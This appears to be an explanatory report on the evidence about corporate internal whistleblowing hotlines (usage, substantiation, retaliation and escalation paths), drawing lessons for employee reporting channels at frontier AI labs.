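# Do Internal Whistleblowing Hotlines Work? The Corporate Evidence and What It Predicts for Frontier AI Labs

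## What an internal hotline is and what it would mean for one to work

An internal whistleblowing hotline is a channel through which people can report misconduct in a company to the company itself. It may be a telephone number, a web form or an email address, and is also called an ethics line, helpline or speak-up line. Employees are the main users, though many companies also open the line to contractors, suppliers and customers. Laws in the United States and the European Union require many companies to have one. Advocates see hotlines as a way for a company to learn of wrongdoing early, while it can still stop it. However, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, quotes an attorney who thinks that many employers set up hotlines merely to protect themselves from legal liability and never follow up on the complaints.

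The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence as well. Several frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks, which are commitments about how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold of danger. Outsiders can check only part of what happens inside a lab, so an employee may be the first or only person to notice a breach. Labs therefore offer internal reporting channels as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, provides for anonymous or named reports of possible noncompliance and for quarterly updates to the board about them. These channels are too new to have produced much evidence. Corporate hotlines have taken reports of fraud, bribery, harassment and safety violations for decades, and they provide the largest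 body of experience for predicting how the labs' channels will perform.

### Who hears the report, and who knows its author

According to *The Sound of Silence*, perhaps the most common definition of whistleblowing dates from 1985: current or former members of an organization disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who "may be able to effect action." This covers both internal reporting, to a supervisor, the hotline or the board, and external reporting, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or another outsider. A hotline is one of several internal routes, so an employee who tells a supervisor has reported internally, but the report won't appear in the hotline's records.

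ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes confidential reports from anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it but shares the name only with people who need it, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. The recipient of an anonymous report is not told the name. An anonymous reporter therefore doesn't have to rely on other people's discretion, as a confidential one does, but the details of the report may still identify them if only a few people knew the facts. Both kinds of report exist largely because of retaliation, which is harm done to a person for having reported, from exclusion by colleagues to dismissal.

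### How a company handles a report

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department notices a manager approving invoices from a supplier that does not seem to exist, and reports it to the company's hotline by phone or through a form. At Shell, the oil company, an independent vendor takes calls and web reports around the clock and passes them to the company. At other companies, internal staff do this. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* gives rough proportions from a survey that ACFE and The IIA, professional bodies for fraud examiners and internal auditors, conducted among their members in December 2022 and January 2023. Among respondents whose employers had a hotline, 41% said that internal staff alone ran it, 43% said that staff and an outside vendor ran it together, and 11% said that a vendor ran all of it. Many respondents run or audit hotlines for a living, so their answers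 are more reliable on how a hotline is structured than on how well it works.

The clerk then gets a case number and a PIN or password. These are a convenience for a reporter who has given a name, but an anonymous reporter has no other way to hold a conversation. *What to Expect During the Investigation Process*, the user instructions for one hotline in operation, tells reporters to log back in within seven to ten business days to look for questions from the investigator. A reporter who loses the login details has to submit a new report.

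The next step is triage, in which someone decides what kind of case this is, how urgent it is and who should take it. A harassment complaint will typically go to human resources and a physical hazard to the safety department, while the clerk's invoices belong with internal audit or the company's lawyers. A case can also end at this step. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) developed a nine-step template, the *Model Speak Up Policy*, with business and civil-society representatives for a project in Myanmar. Under this template, the person who screens a report may find it inadmissible and should then explain why to the reporter, within a suggested one to three working days. It matters a good deal who does the screening. One Canadian fraud examiner who answered the ACFE and IIA survey had frequently seen a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive judge the merit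 of complaints, so a complaint could disappear without the board hearing of it.

If the case goes forward, an investigator interviews people, reads the records and writes up the findings. ISO's definition of an investigation includes the word "independent," which companies interpret in different ways. Shell usually appoints a trained investigator from the country concerned, for local expertise, and if the allegation proves true, the local operating company decides how to respond. A worldwide hotline can therefore leave the final decision to managers who work close to the problem. The UNODC template involves more people between the finding and the penalty. Investigators report to a compliance committee, which makes a recommendation, and management and human resources act on it. The template suggests seven to thirty working days for all of this.

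When the company closes the case, it records the outcome and tells the clerk that the case is over, but seldom much else. Soltes attributes this silence to worries about litigation and privacy, and notes that even when a company dismisses somebody, the person who reported them typically doesn't hear about it from the company. Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Effective Speak-Up Arrangements*, counts anonymous reports and legal constraints among the barriers to a response that staff can see. The clerk may therefore be unable to tell whether the company quietly disciplined the manager or did nothing. The clerk's colleagues, who may later have something to report, know even less.

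Last, whoever runs the hotline sends a summary to the board, often quarterly and often through the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee a listed company's accounts and auditors. One item on a Journal of Accountancy checklist is whether the company logs every call and its follow-up, so that internal auditors can test the records and the committee can oversee them. Without such a log, directors' only information about the hotline is what management chooses to put in the summary.

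A hotline can receive useful reports that the company then fails to investigate. Soltes gives the example of ADT, a large security-systems company, drawing on its forensic audit manager's account in a trade magazine. The hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the ones that contained usable information. When investigators uncovered a scheme to misappropriate company assets, they found more than seven earlier hotline calls, going back two years, that could have led them to it. The manager put the cost of inaction at more than $100,000 and thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

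### Five senses of "work"

Employees used ADT's hotline, and at least some of what they reported was true. ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. ADT carried out some of the activities but did not achieve the results. Much of the disagreement about whether hotlines work arises because people mean different things by "work", so it helps to distinguish five meanings and consider what data would be relevant to each.

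In the weakest sense, a hotline works if people use it. Hotline records can show this, usually as report volume, the number of reports per 100 employees in a year. Employee surveys can also show whether staff know the line exists. But a rise in volume doesn't show why people are reporting more. Linde's *Integrity Hotline Reports*, a short table that the industrial gas company publishes, lists 546 reports for 2022 and 796 for 2025. Staff may have come to trust the line more, they may have had more misconduct to report, or the company may have advertised the line better.

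A hotline may also work in the sense that it brings in true reports. The usual measure is the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that the organization's own investigators judged wholly or partly true. A careless or biased investigator will therefore lower the rate even when the reports are accurate. Published figures do not always allow the rate to be calculated. Linde lists 593 substantiated issues for 2025 next to its 796 reports, but a single report may raise several issues, so dividing one number by the other does not give a substantiation rate.

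Another measure of a hotline is whether the company investigates reports and acts on what it finds. Somebody independent can check this by reading the case files, or by sending in test reports and seeing what happens, as Soltes did with the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. A hotline fails on this measure if it is a paper hotline, meaning that it exists in the company's documents but does not function in practice, or that its reports lead to nothing.

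For most people outside the company, a hotline works if it ends harm sooner or reduces it. Near (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, used a similar standard, asking when whistleblowers succeed in getting wrongdoing stopped, and complained that empirical research on this was "woefully absent." Showing that a hotline meets this standard would require data on how long misconduct lasted and how much harm it did, and an estimate of what would have happened without the hotline. That estimate is hard to make. If frauds that surface through a hotline are shorter than those that surface through a police investigation, the hotline may have cut them short, or they may have been simpler from the start.

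Finally, a hotline may deter misconduct. A manager who knows that any clerk can report a false invoice may never approve one. To detect this effect, researchers would need to compare rates of misconduct in otherwise similar companies with and without hotlines, or in the same companies before and after they introduced one. They would also need a measure of misconduct that does not depend on the hotline. Hotline records are of little use here because a hotline that deterred all wrongdoing would receive no reports of it, and neither would one that nobody trusted.

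Companies mostly measure what is easier to measure. In the ACFE and IIA survey, 66% of executives and directors said their organizations judge the hotline by the number of complaints in a period, 47% said by the percentage that investigators looked into or substantiated, and 11% said they use no metrics. US prosecutors go somewhat further when they assess a company's compliance program, meaning its rules, training, monitoring and reporting channels. Dorsey & Whitney's *DOJ Updates the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Program Memorandum* explains that they ask whether the program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. For the hotline, Bloomberg Law's *Updated DOJ Guidance Should Spark Whistleblower Compliance Check-Up* says they look at how often people use it, whether employees know about it, and who investigates the complaints and how. A company could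 answer all these questions about use and follow-up well without knowing whether its hotline had reduced any harm.

### The reporting chain

Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, proposed treating whistleblowing as a process, in which members of an organization make decisions and those in authority react. The same idea can take a simple arithmetical form. For a hotline to stop a piece of misconduct, somebody has to see it, somebody who saw it has to report it, the report has to reach a person independent of the wrongdoer, that person has to have it investigated, and the company has to act on the findings. The chance that all five happen is a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

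P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(reported | seen) × P(reaches someone independent | reported) × P(investigated | reaches someone independent) × P(acted on | investigated)

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is about 0.10, so the hotline stops only one case of misconduct in ten even though each step succeeds at least half the time. The table shows how that 10% changes when one step improves and the others stay the same.

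| Link | Invented value | Result if the link gains 10 points | Result if the link becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.8 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Reported | 0.6 | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| Reaches someone independent | 0.5 | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Investigated | 0.7 | 11.5% | 14.4% |
| Acted on | 0.6 | 11.8% | 16.8% |

Doubling the probability of any link would double the result, but only the weakest link here is low enough to double. A company that uses posters and training to raise the probability of reporting from 0.6 to 0.7 gains less than one that stops accused executives from intercepting reports.

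The model doesn't account for time, and a chain that succeeds after two years, as at ADT, may succeed too late. Nor does it account for how the links affect one another over time. Employees who believe that nothing happens to reports will stop making them, so a weak last link can weaken the second. The chain also concerns incidents, whereas surveys generally ask individual witnesses. If three people see the same misconduct and each independently has a 60% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 94%. Real witnesses are unlikely to be independent, since they share a boss and probably the same fears, so the true figure would lie between 60% and 94%.

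Estimating the links from real data runs into selection bias, which arises when the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. Hotline records include only concerns that somebody reported, surveys of fraud cases include only frauds that somebody discovered, and lawsuits include only disputes that reached a court. If the best-hidden misconduct is also the most serious, all three sources will overstate how much gets caught. Researchers have to ask employees directly to learn about misconduct they saw but didn't report.

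## Whether employees who see misconduct report it

Depending on the survey, between 40% and 72% of employees who saw misconduct say they reported it. In the two surveys with the most detail on retaliation, nearly half of those who reported misconduct say they experienced retaliation.

### Two large surveys

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US nonprofit that takes funding from corporations, has run its Global Business Ethics Survey since 1994. For ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), the polling firm Ipsos questioned 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. All were adults working at least 20 hours a week for a single employer. ECI counted employees as witnesses if they had observed at least one of 26 listed types of misconduct in the previous 12 months. In the median country, 65% of employees were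 witnesses. Of these witnesses, 72% said they had reported what they saw, and 46% of those who reported said they experienced retaliation after some or all of their reports.

The Institute of Business Ethics (IBE), a British charity, surveys fewer people and asks a broader question. It asks interviewees whether, in the past year at work, they have been aware of conduct by their employer or colleagues "that you thought violated either the law or your organisation's ethical standards" (*Ethics at Work*, 2021). It asks those who say yes whether they raised a concern with management, with another appropriate person or through any other mechanism, and asks those who did whether they experienced "any personal disadvantage or any form of retaliation" for it. In 2024 the IBE surveyed more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. A quarter had been aware of misconduct, and 64% of them had spoken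 up. Of those who spoke up, 46% reported retaliation, the same share as in ECI's survey. The UK figures were lower, with 18% aware of misconduct, 63% of them speaking up and 29% of those who spoke up reporting retaliation.

Multiplying these shares gives the number of people at each stage for every 100 employees.

| Per 100 employees | ECI, 42 countries | Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries | Institute of Business Ethics, UK only |
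|---|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 65 | 25 | 18 |
| Saw it and stayed silent | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Saw it and reported it | 47 | 16 | 11 |
| Reported it and experienced retaliation | 22 | 7 | 3 |

The ECI column is approximate because its figures are calculated by multiplying medians that may come from different countries. If the survey figures are accurate, roughly two-thirds of witnesses report misconduct, and only 35% to 45% of witnesses do so without facing retaliation.

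The share of misconduct that gets reported may be higher than two-thirds if incidents often have several witnesses. It could also be lower, because someone who saw three kinds of misconduct and reported only the least serious may count as a reporter. "Reported" also includes telling a supervisor, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people used a hotline.

### What the respondents have to judge for themselves

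The two surveys agree fairly well on how many witnesses report, but ECI finds more than twice as many witnesses. Differences between the countries may explain some of the gap, but the questions probably explain more. A list of 26 items reminds people of things they had forgotten or had never thought of as violations, whereas a single general question leaves them to decide what qualifies. Even fewer people count as witnesses when the question is narrower. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) asked 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Fewer than one in five had.

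Much of the misconduct employees are aware of is mistreatment of people rather than fraud. Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace* reports that, in the 2024 Institute of Business Ethics survey, 35% of those aware of misconduct mentioned abuse of authority and 32% bullying and harassment. The Institute puts the figure for bribery or corruption at only 13%. Someone whose manager bullies them has first-hand knowledge and a personal reason to complain, while a clerk who finds a suspicious invoice has neither. A reporting rate that combines the two kinds of misconduct may therefore overstate how likely the clerk is to report.

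Other surveys find lower rates. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell's analysis for the polling company Gallup, found that 40% of employees who knew of unethical behavior reported it, down seven points from before the pandemic. The averages in Oelrich's survey imply that about 43% of those who had suspected a serious economic crime reported it. These results suggest that 0.72 is near the top of the plausible range for the reporting rate, and that 0.4 may be more accurate for serious financial crime.

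Whether something counts as retaliation is also a matter of judgment. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) describes an earlier US edition of the ECI survey in which 22% of those who reported misconduct said they had experienced some form of retaliation, up from 15% two years before. The retaliation ranged from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts. An employee may mistake deserved criticism for retaliation, or may never learn that they were denied a promotion because they reported. The first error raises the measured rate and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

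The surveys are likely to miss some of the worst cases of retaliation. ECI questions only people who currently have a job, so the sample excludes anyone who lost theirs for reporting and is still looking for work. People who reported shortly before the survey also may not have experienced all the retaliation yet, because ECI's earlier research found that it starts within three weeks of a report and generally continues over the next 12 months or longer.

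### Percentages of different groups

A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY found that 16% of employees had faced retaliation or witnessed adverse consequences for someone else who reported misconduct. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46%, because EY gives it as a share of employees, while ECI and the Institute of Business Ethics give theirs as a share of people who reported. As a share of all employees, as in the table above, ECI's retaliation rate is 22% and the institute's is 7%, so EY's figure falls between them even though it includes witnesses. The survey covered 5,464 board members, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

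The same problem affects EY's most striking result, that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, against 19% of employees. Directors may be more reluctant to report, or they may learn of more misconduct. It isn't possible to tell which without knowing how many people in each group had a concern. In the 2021 Institute of Business Ethics survey, which asked only people aware of misconduct whether they had spoken up, 71% of managers had done so, compared with 45% of other staff.

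Comparisons over time are also unreliable. ECI calls its 72% reporting rate a record, four points above 2020. However, its global median covered 10 countries in earlier editions and 42 in 2023, and it had changed its questions on reporting and retaliation in the last two updates. Its US figure for retaliation rose even more, from 22% in 2013 to 44% in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Employers may have retaliated much more often, or employees may have become more willing to describe what happened to them as retaliation.

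The Institute of Business Ethics also changes its list of countries between surveys. In the ten countries with earlier data, the average share of witnesses who had spoken up fell from 57% in 2018 to 53% in 2021. The 2021 average for all 13 countries surveyed was 57%, so adding three countries masked the decline. The rise to 64% in 2024 compares 16 countries with 13, so some of it may also come from the added countries.

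Single-country results are also imprecise because few respondents reach the last question, which is about retaliation. CIR Magazine's *Bullying and sexual harassment going unreported in the workplace* gives the UK sample for 2024 as 753 people. About 136 of them would have been aware of misconduct and about 85 would have spoken up, so the UK retaliation rate of 29% represents some 25 people. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 20% to 40%. The institute describes the fall from 45% in 2021 as significant, but in its 2021 report it warned readers to treat the country figures on retaliation as indicative only.

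### Why witnesses stay silent

Employees who don't report misconduct most often say that they didn't believe the organization would take corrective action or that they feared for their job. In the 2024 Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% of those who had stayed silent gave each reason, the same as in 2021. In the UK, the figures were 42% and 40%, but they were based on only about 50 people.

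Employees fear more than dismissal. In ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which uses the same 42-country data, 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm when they considered whether to report. These risks included retaliation by managers or coworkers and being labeled a snitch. Twenty-four percent did not trust the company to keep their report confidential. A hotline that accepts anonymous reports could ease the worry about confidentiality, but it would not reassure an employee who expects the company to ignore the report.

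Doubt about the facts is harder to measure. The 2021 Institute of Business Ethics questionnaire let people answer that they hadn't thought the issue serious at the time, and fewer chose this than chose fear or futility. But it had no option for being unsure whether misconduct had taken place. The question about silence also went only to people who had said they were aware of conduct they thought was a violation. Someone who noticed an odd invoice, couldn't tell whether it was false and let the matter drop might well have answered no to that earlier question, and so would count neither as a witness nor as someone who stayed silent. The surveys therefore probably understate the role of doubt and overstate how often people report ambiguous evidence.

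Employees who trust their employer report misconduct more often. Wetherell and Pendell found that the reporting rate was 24 percentage points higher among employees who strongly agreed that their employer would do what is right if they raised a concern. In ECI's data, 82% of witnesses reported in workplaces with a strong "speak-up culture" and 61% in those with a weak one. In 2021, the Institute of Business Ethics found a larger gap for comprehensive ethics programs, which it defines as a written code, a confidential reporting channel, training and an advice line. Among witnesses who knew their organization had all four, 72% had spoken up, compared with 36% in organizations without a program.

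These comparisons don't establish that a company can double its reporting rate by setting up a hotline and some training. Managers are more likely than other staff both to know about the program and to speak up, so some of the gap may be due to rank. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who reports something and gets a good response learns that the channel exists and that the employer can be trusted. ECI's comparison is also partly circular, because its measure of a strong culture includes whether employees fear retaliation for speaking up.

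### What people say they would do

Many more people say they would report misconduct than do so. Gallup found in 2020 that nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behavior if they saw it in future, but only four in ten had done so. EY cites a similar gap from a 2024 report by Ethisphere, the company behind the World's Most Ethical Companies list, in which 93% were willing to report but only 50% of those who directly observed misconduct had. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 Americans, one-third said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. But one-third is smaller than the share who had not reported in either the Gallup or the Ethisphere figures, so if anything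 its respondents may have been too optimistic about themselves.

Much academic research on whistleblowing relies on hypothetical cases because real whistleblowers are hard to find and companies are reluctant to let researchers look for them. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total, in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted whether people said they would report misconduct better than they predicted whether people actually reported it.

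One plausible explanation is that a hypothetical case removes most of what makes the decision difficult. The respondent reads that fraud has occurred, whereas a real witness has to work that out, and the imagined manager can't harm the respondent. But the meta-analysis compared studies of intention with studies of behavior rather than following the same people from one to the other, and Oelrich points out that these studies used different designs. For several factors, the meta-analysis had data on only intention or only behavior.

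Oelrich's own survey covered both real and hypothetical reporting. Employees who had suspected a serious economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and everyone else said how likely they would be to report one. Those imagining the situation were more inclined to report than those who had faced it. Fear of retaliation reduced reporting in both groups, but by more in real cases. With fear and reporting both measured on five-point scales, each additional point of fear went with a drop of 0.32 points in real reporting and 0.08 points in hypothetical reporting. Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them.

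The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from these two numbers. Real decisions could only score 1 or 5, while hypothetical answers could fall anywhere in between, which alone makes effects on real decisions look larger. When Oelrich kept only the most definite hypothetical answers, the difference almost disappeared. The result is also hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, which found weaker relationships for real reporting. Both studies still indicate that hypothetical answers are a poor guide to how much any one factor matters.

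Oelrich also looked at compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training. Employees who knew of more such measures were more likely to report, but they were no less afraid of retaliation. If that holds elsewhere, a compliance program may convince people that reporting is right without making them feel safe doing it.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Case studies can show in more detail than surveys what happened to people after they reported. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 whistleblowers from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.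 Governments account for 43% of them, and intelligence is the most common field.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 17 (57%) suffered retaliation. The sources left three other cases unclear, so the share could be as high as 67%. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, although it had a positive effect for at least 17%.

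These rates are higher than the 46% in the large surveys, but a sample of 30 is too small to show a real difference. Even if 46% is the true rate among all employees who report misconduct, well-known cases would probably show more retaliation. Journalists are more likely to write about a fired employee than about a problem the company quietly corrected, and the employee may also file a lawsuit that puts the case on the public record. If retaliation made a case twice as likely to become famous, it would appear in 92 of every 146 famous cases, or 63%, which is within Beri and Baker's range.

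The severity of retaliation is harder to compare. A snub from a colleague can count as retaliation in a survey but would seldom make the news, so the 60% of famous whistleblowers and the 46% of ordinary ones who faced retaliation may have experienced quite different things. The case studies show how bad retaliation can become when a dispute is public, but they give no reliable estimate of what an employee risks by calling a hotline.

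Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias toward fame and think it explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, since lists of notable people include few whose names are unknown. They are more confident about motives. At least 87% appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and the evidence on the rest was unclear. Because whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. They also note that an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found similar motives. At least a third of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers also appeared to hold a grudge, and at least 27% had a financial motive.

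The deterrents match those in the surveys. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% stood to lose socially. All of them reported anyway, so these deterrents don't distinguish people who report from people who stay silent. Finding out what does would require comparable information on colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet, which Beri and Baker found too sparse to publish.

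Their figures on where people reported are the most relevant to hotlines. Fifteen of the 30 made their first report inside the organization and 15 outside it. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside, so at least ten of the 15 who started internally later gave up on internal channels or added an external one. These figures are also probably the most distorted by fame, because most of these people would never have appeared on a list of famous whistleblowers if their employers had acted on the first report.

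## Whom employees tell: supervisors, hotlines and outsiders

Most employees who report misconduct tell their own manager first, and very few start with a hotline. The most detailed figures come from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people who have seen wrongdoing at work but doesn't run company hotlines or investigate complaints. For *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) coded the charity's advisers' notes on 1,000 people who phoned between August 2009 and December 2010. Of these, 868 had already raised their concern, and the notes show whom they told on each attempt.

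| Recipient | First attempt (868 people) | Second attempt (484) | Third attempt (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 4% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% |
| The wrongdoer | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Union | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Other outside body, such as the police or a professional body | 2% | 11% | 13% |
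| Media and others | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The table counts hotlines together with internal audit and compliance staff, so at most 4% of callers began with a hotline. Some callers probably had no hotline to use, since many worked in care homes, schools and charities. But the sample probably understates how many concerns go to managers, because people whose manager promptly fixed the problem had little reason to phone an advice line. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service that wasn't limited to people who had sought advice. About 60% of those staff had gone to their line manager first.

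### A rough estimate of the hotline's share

Comparing hotline records with the employee surveys gives another estimate of the share of reports that hotlines receive. For its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, NAVEX, which sells hotline services and software, pooled 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. These organizations have about 77 million employees, so they received 3.1 reports per 100 employees. Phone lines and web forms brought in 59% of the reports, or 1.8 per 100 employees. About 47 in 100 employees in ECI's survey said they had reported misconduct in the past year, as did about 16 in 100 in the Institute of Business Ethics survey. If NAVEX's clients are similar to the workplaces surveyed, phone lines and web forms received about 4% of reports based on ECI's survey and 11% based on the institute's.

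These percentages are approximate. The surveys count people while NAVEX counts reports, some of which come from customers and suppliers. NAVEX also groups emails with open-door conversations under "other", so some hotline reports are missing from the 1.8 figure. But even if every report the companies logged had come through a hotline, the shares would be only 7% and 19%.

Organizations that record concerns from all sources log a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 at those that record only phone and web reports. The two groups may differ in other ways, and NAVEX sells the software for keeping the fuller record. Still, a board that sees only phone and web reports may see less than half of what its managers and human resources staff have heard.

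Supervisors are also the most common recipients of informal tips about fraud. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud examiners about cases they had investigated, 32% of people who tipped off the organization without using a formal mechanism told their direct supervisor. Whispli's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a hotline vendor's summary of the same survey, reports that 15% told a fraud investigation team, 14% an executive and 8% a coworker. Whispli presents these as shares of all tips, but ACFE's text applies them to people who bypassed the formal mechanisms. Some tipsters were customers or vendors, who have no supervisor at the company, so the supervisor's share among employees is probably higher than 32%.

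ACFE also reports that 46% of tips through formal mechanisms came by web form, 34% by email and 23% by phone. These percentages have a different base from the 32%, so they can't be combined with it to give the hotline's share of all tips. The survey leaves out any fraud that a supervisor heard about and ignored, unless somebody else later discovered it.

### What hotline records leave out

Suppose the clerk with the suspicious invoices tells the head of accounts, who stops the payments and disciplines the manager. The hotline has no record of this. It also has no record if the head of accounts is a friend of the manager and advises the clerk to forget the matter. Hotline data therefore exclude many of the cases in which internal reporting worked best and many in which it failed completely. A company may have few hotline reports because its supervisors solve problems or because they suppress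 them.

The cases that reach a hotline are not a random sample of all cases. Vandekerckhove and Phillips's percentages imply that callers used audit, compliance or a hotline about 107 times, and that about two-thirds of these were second or later attempts, compared with only 14% for line managers. Specialist channels thus served mainly people who had already told someone else.

A second way to report can matter a lot even if few employees use it. In 72% of the advice-line cases the wrongdoer ranked above the caller, so the caller's manager may often have been involved or had reason to protect the person who was. A hotline that takes such cases to someone independent helps where reporting to a manager is most likely to fail. It may also make supervisors take the first report more seriously, because they know the employee can bypass them. Hotline records would not show that benefit, because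 those concerns never reach the hotline.

A hotline is less able to protect employees' identities if they have already raised the concern with a manager. If the clerk has complained to the head of accounts, an anonymous report about the same invoices a month later won't be anonymous to that manager. Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise investigators to assume that other people know who the whistleblower is.

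Some employees use specialist channels more than others. None of the 113 unskilled workers in the sample tried a specialist channel first, and only one of the 63 who made a second attempt used such a channel for it. Professionals, such as nurses, teachers and accountants, used specialist channels for 15% of their second attempts. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that manual workers may see a hotline as just another part of management.

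It is hard to tell from these data whether the second route works better than the first. Of the 21 callers who first reported to audit, compliance or a hotline, 8 (38%) said the wrongdoing had stopped or had high hopes of an investigation. The share was 11% for line managers, 20% for higher management and 53% for regulators. However, these are the callers' impressions, and most of the positive answers were probably hopes of an investigation. For example, none of the 19 people who went to a regulator first said the wrongdoing had stopped. People whose concerns had been settled also had little reason to call, so the sample can't show which recipient settles the most concerns.

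### From the supervisor upward and then outward

Of the 868 callers, 56% had raised their concern at least twice. Sixty-four people went from the line manager to higher management, the most common multi-step path. Another 27 went from the line manager straight to a regulator, and 19 to a specialist channel. Callers raised the concern internally in 90% of first attempts, 72% of second attempts and 60% of third attempts. Only 22 people had made a fourth attempt, half of them outside the organization.

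Vandekerckhove and Phillips interpret this as a search for somebody more independent, who may or may not be an outsider. Going from a line manager to higher management fits that interpretation, as does going from higher management to a compliance office. But ten people went the other way, from a specialist channel to higher management, which suggests that employees can keep trusting senior managers for a long time. Of the 37 or so people who started with a specialist channel, only 12 had told nobody else by the time the notes end. The full paths may be longer, because the charity had no record of what people did after their last call.

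By their third attempt to report, callers most often used the company's grievance procedure, which is meant for complaints about how an employee has been treated. They often turned to it after suffering retaliation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips consider it unsuitable for reporting wrongdoing because it requires employees to prove their complaint, when a witness should only have to pass on information.

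Other research they review finds a similar order. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers in the 1990s, many of whom had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager and then senior management, expecting each to fix the problem, and considered going outside only after both failed. Management's attempts to discredit or punish them did much to turn them into determined opponents. In surveys of Australian public employees, 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organization and 90% stayed there.

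### What people paid by the SEC had done first

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, pays whistleblowers whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2021, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. The National Law Review reports that more than 75% of these insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew. That figure may therefore include employees who assumed their supervisor knew and never reported the problem internally.

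Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, counts only 108 award recipients that year, so about 65 were insiders and about 50 of those met the SEC's test. Many had reported internally several times, according to Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022). From the program's start to September 2023, the SEC received 82,775 tips and paid 397 people, about one for every 200 tips, by NAVEX's calculation. The people it didn't pay may have been more or less likely to try their employer first.

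The share who had first reported inside was lower in 2021 than in earlier years, but employees hadn't necessarily lost faith in internal channels. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the law behind the SEC program protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* points out that this gave employees a reason to go to the SEC before, or instead of, their employer. Holland & Knight say the same of rule changes that took effect in December 2020, but these came too late to explain the 2021 awards, because cases take longer than that to go from tip to payment. The SEC also gives employees a reason to report inside, since it may pay a larger percentage to those who used internal channels.

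The SEC has stopped publishing the share of insiders receiving awards who had reported internally. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) shows that 62% of award recipients were insiders. It also describes one person who received more than $37 million after persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and to report itself to the SEC. The internal channel and the regulator both contributed to that result, so it isn't clearly a success or a failure of internal reporting.

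### Two readings of late external reporting

Companies can read the SEC's 75% figure as somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that employees go to their employer first, that the employer usually deals with the problem, and that regulators hear about the few cases that are left. Critics can cite the same figure as evidence that companies heard these people's concerns first and failed to resolve them. They can add that many others probably gave up after reporting internally.

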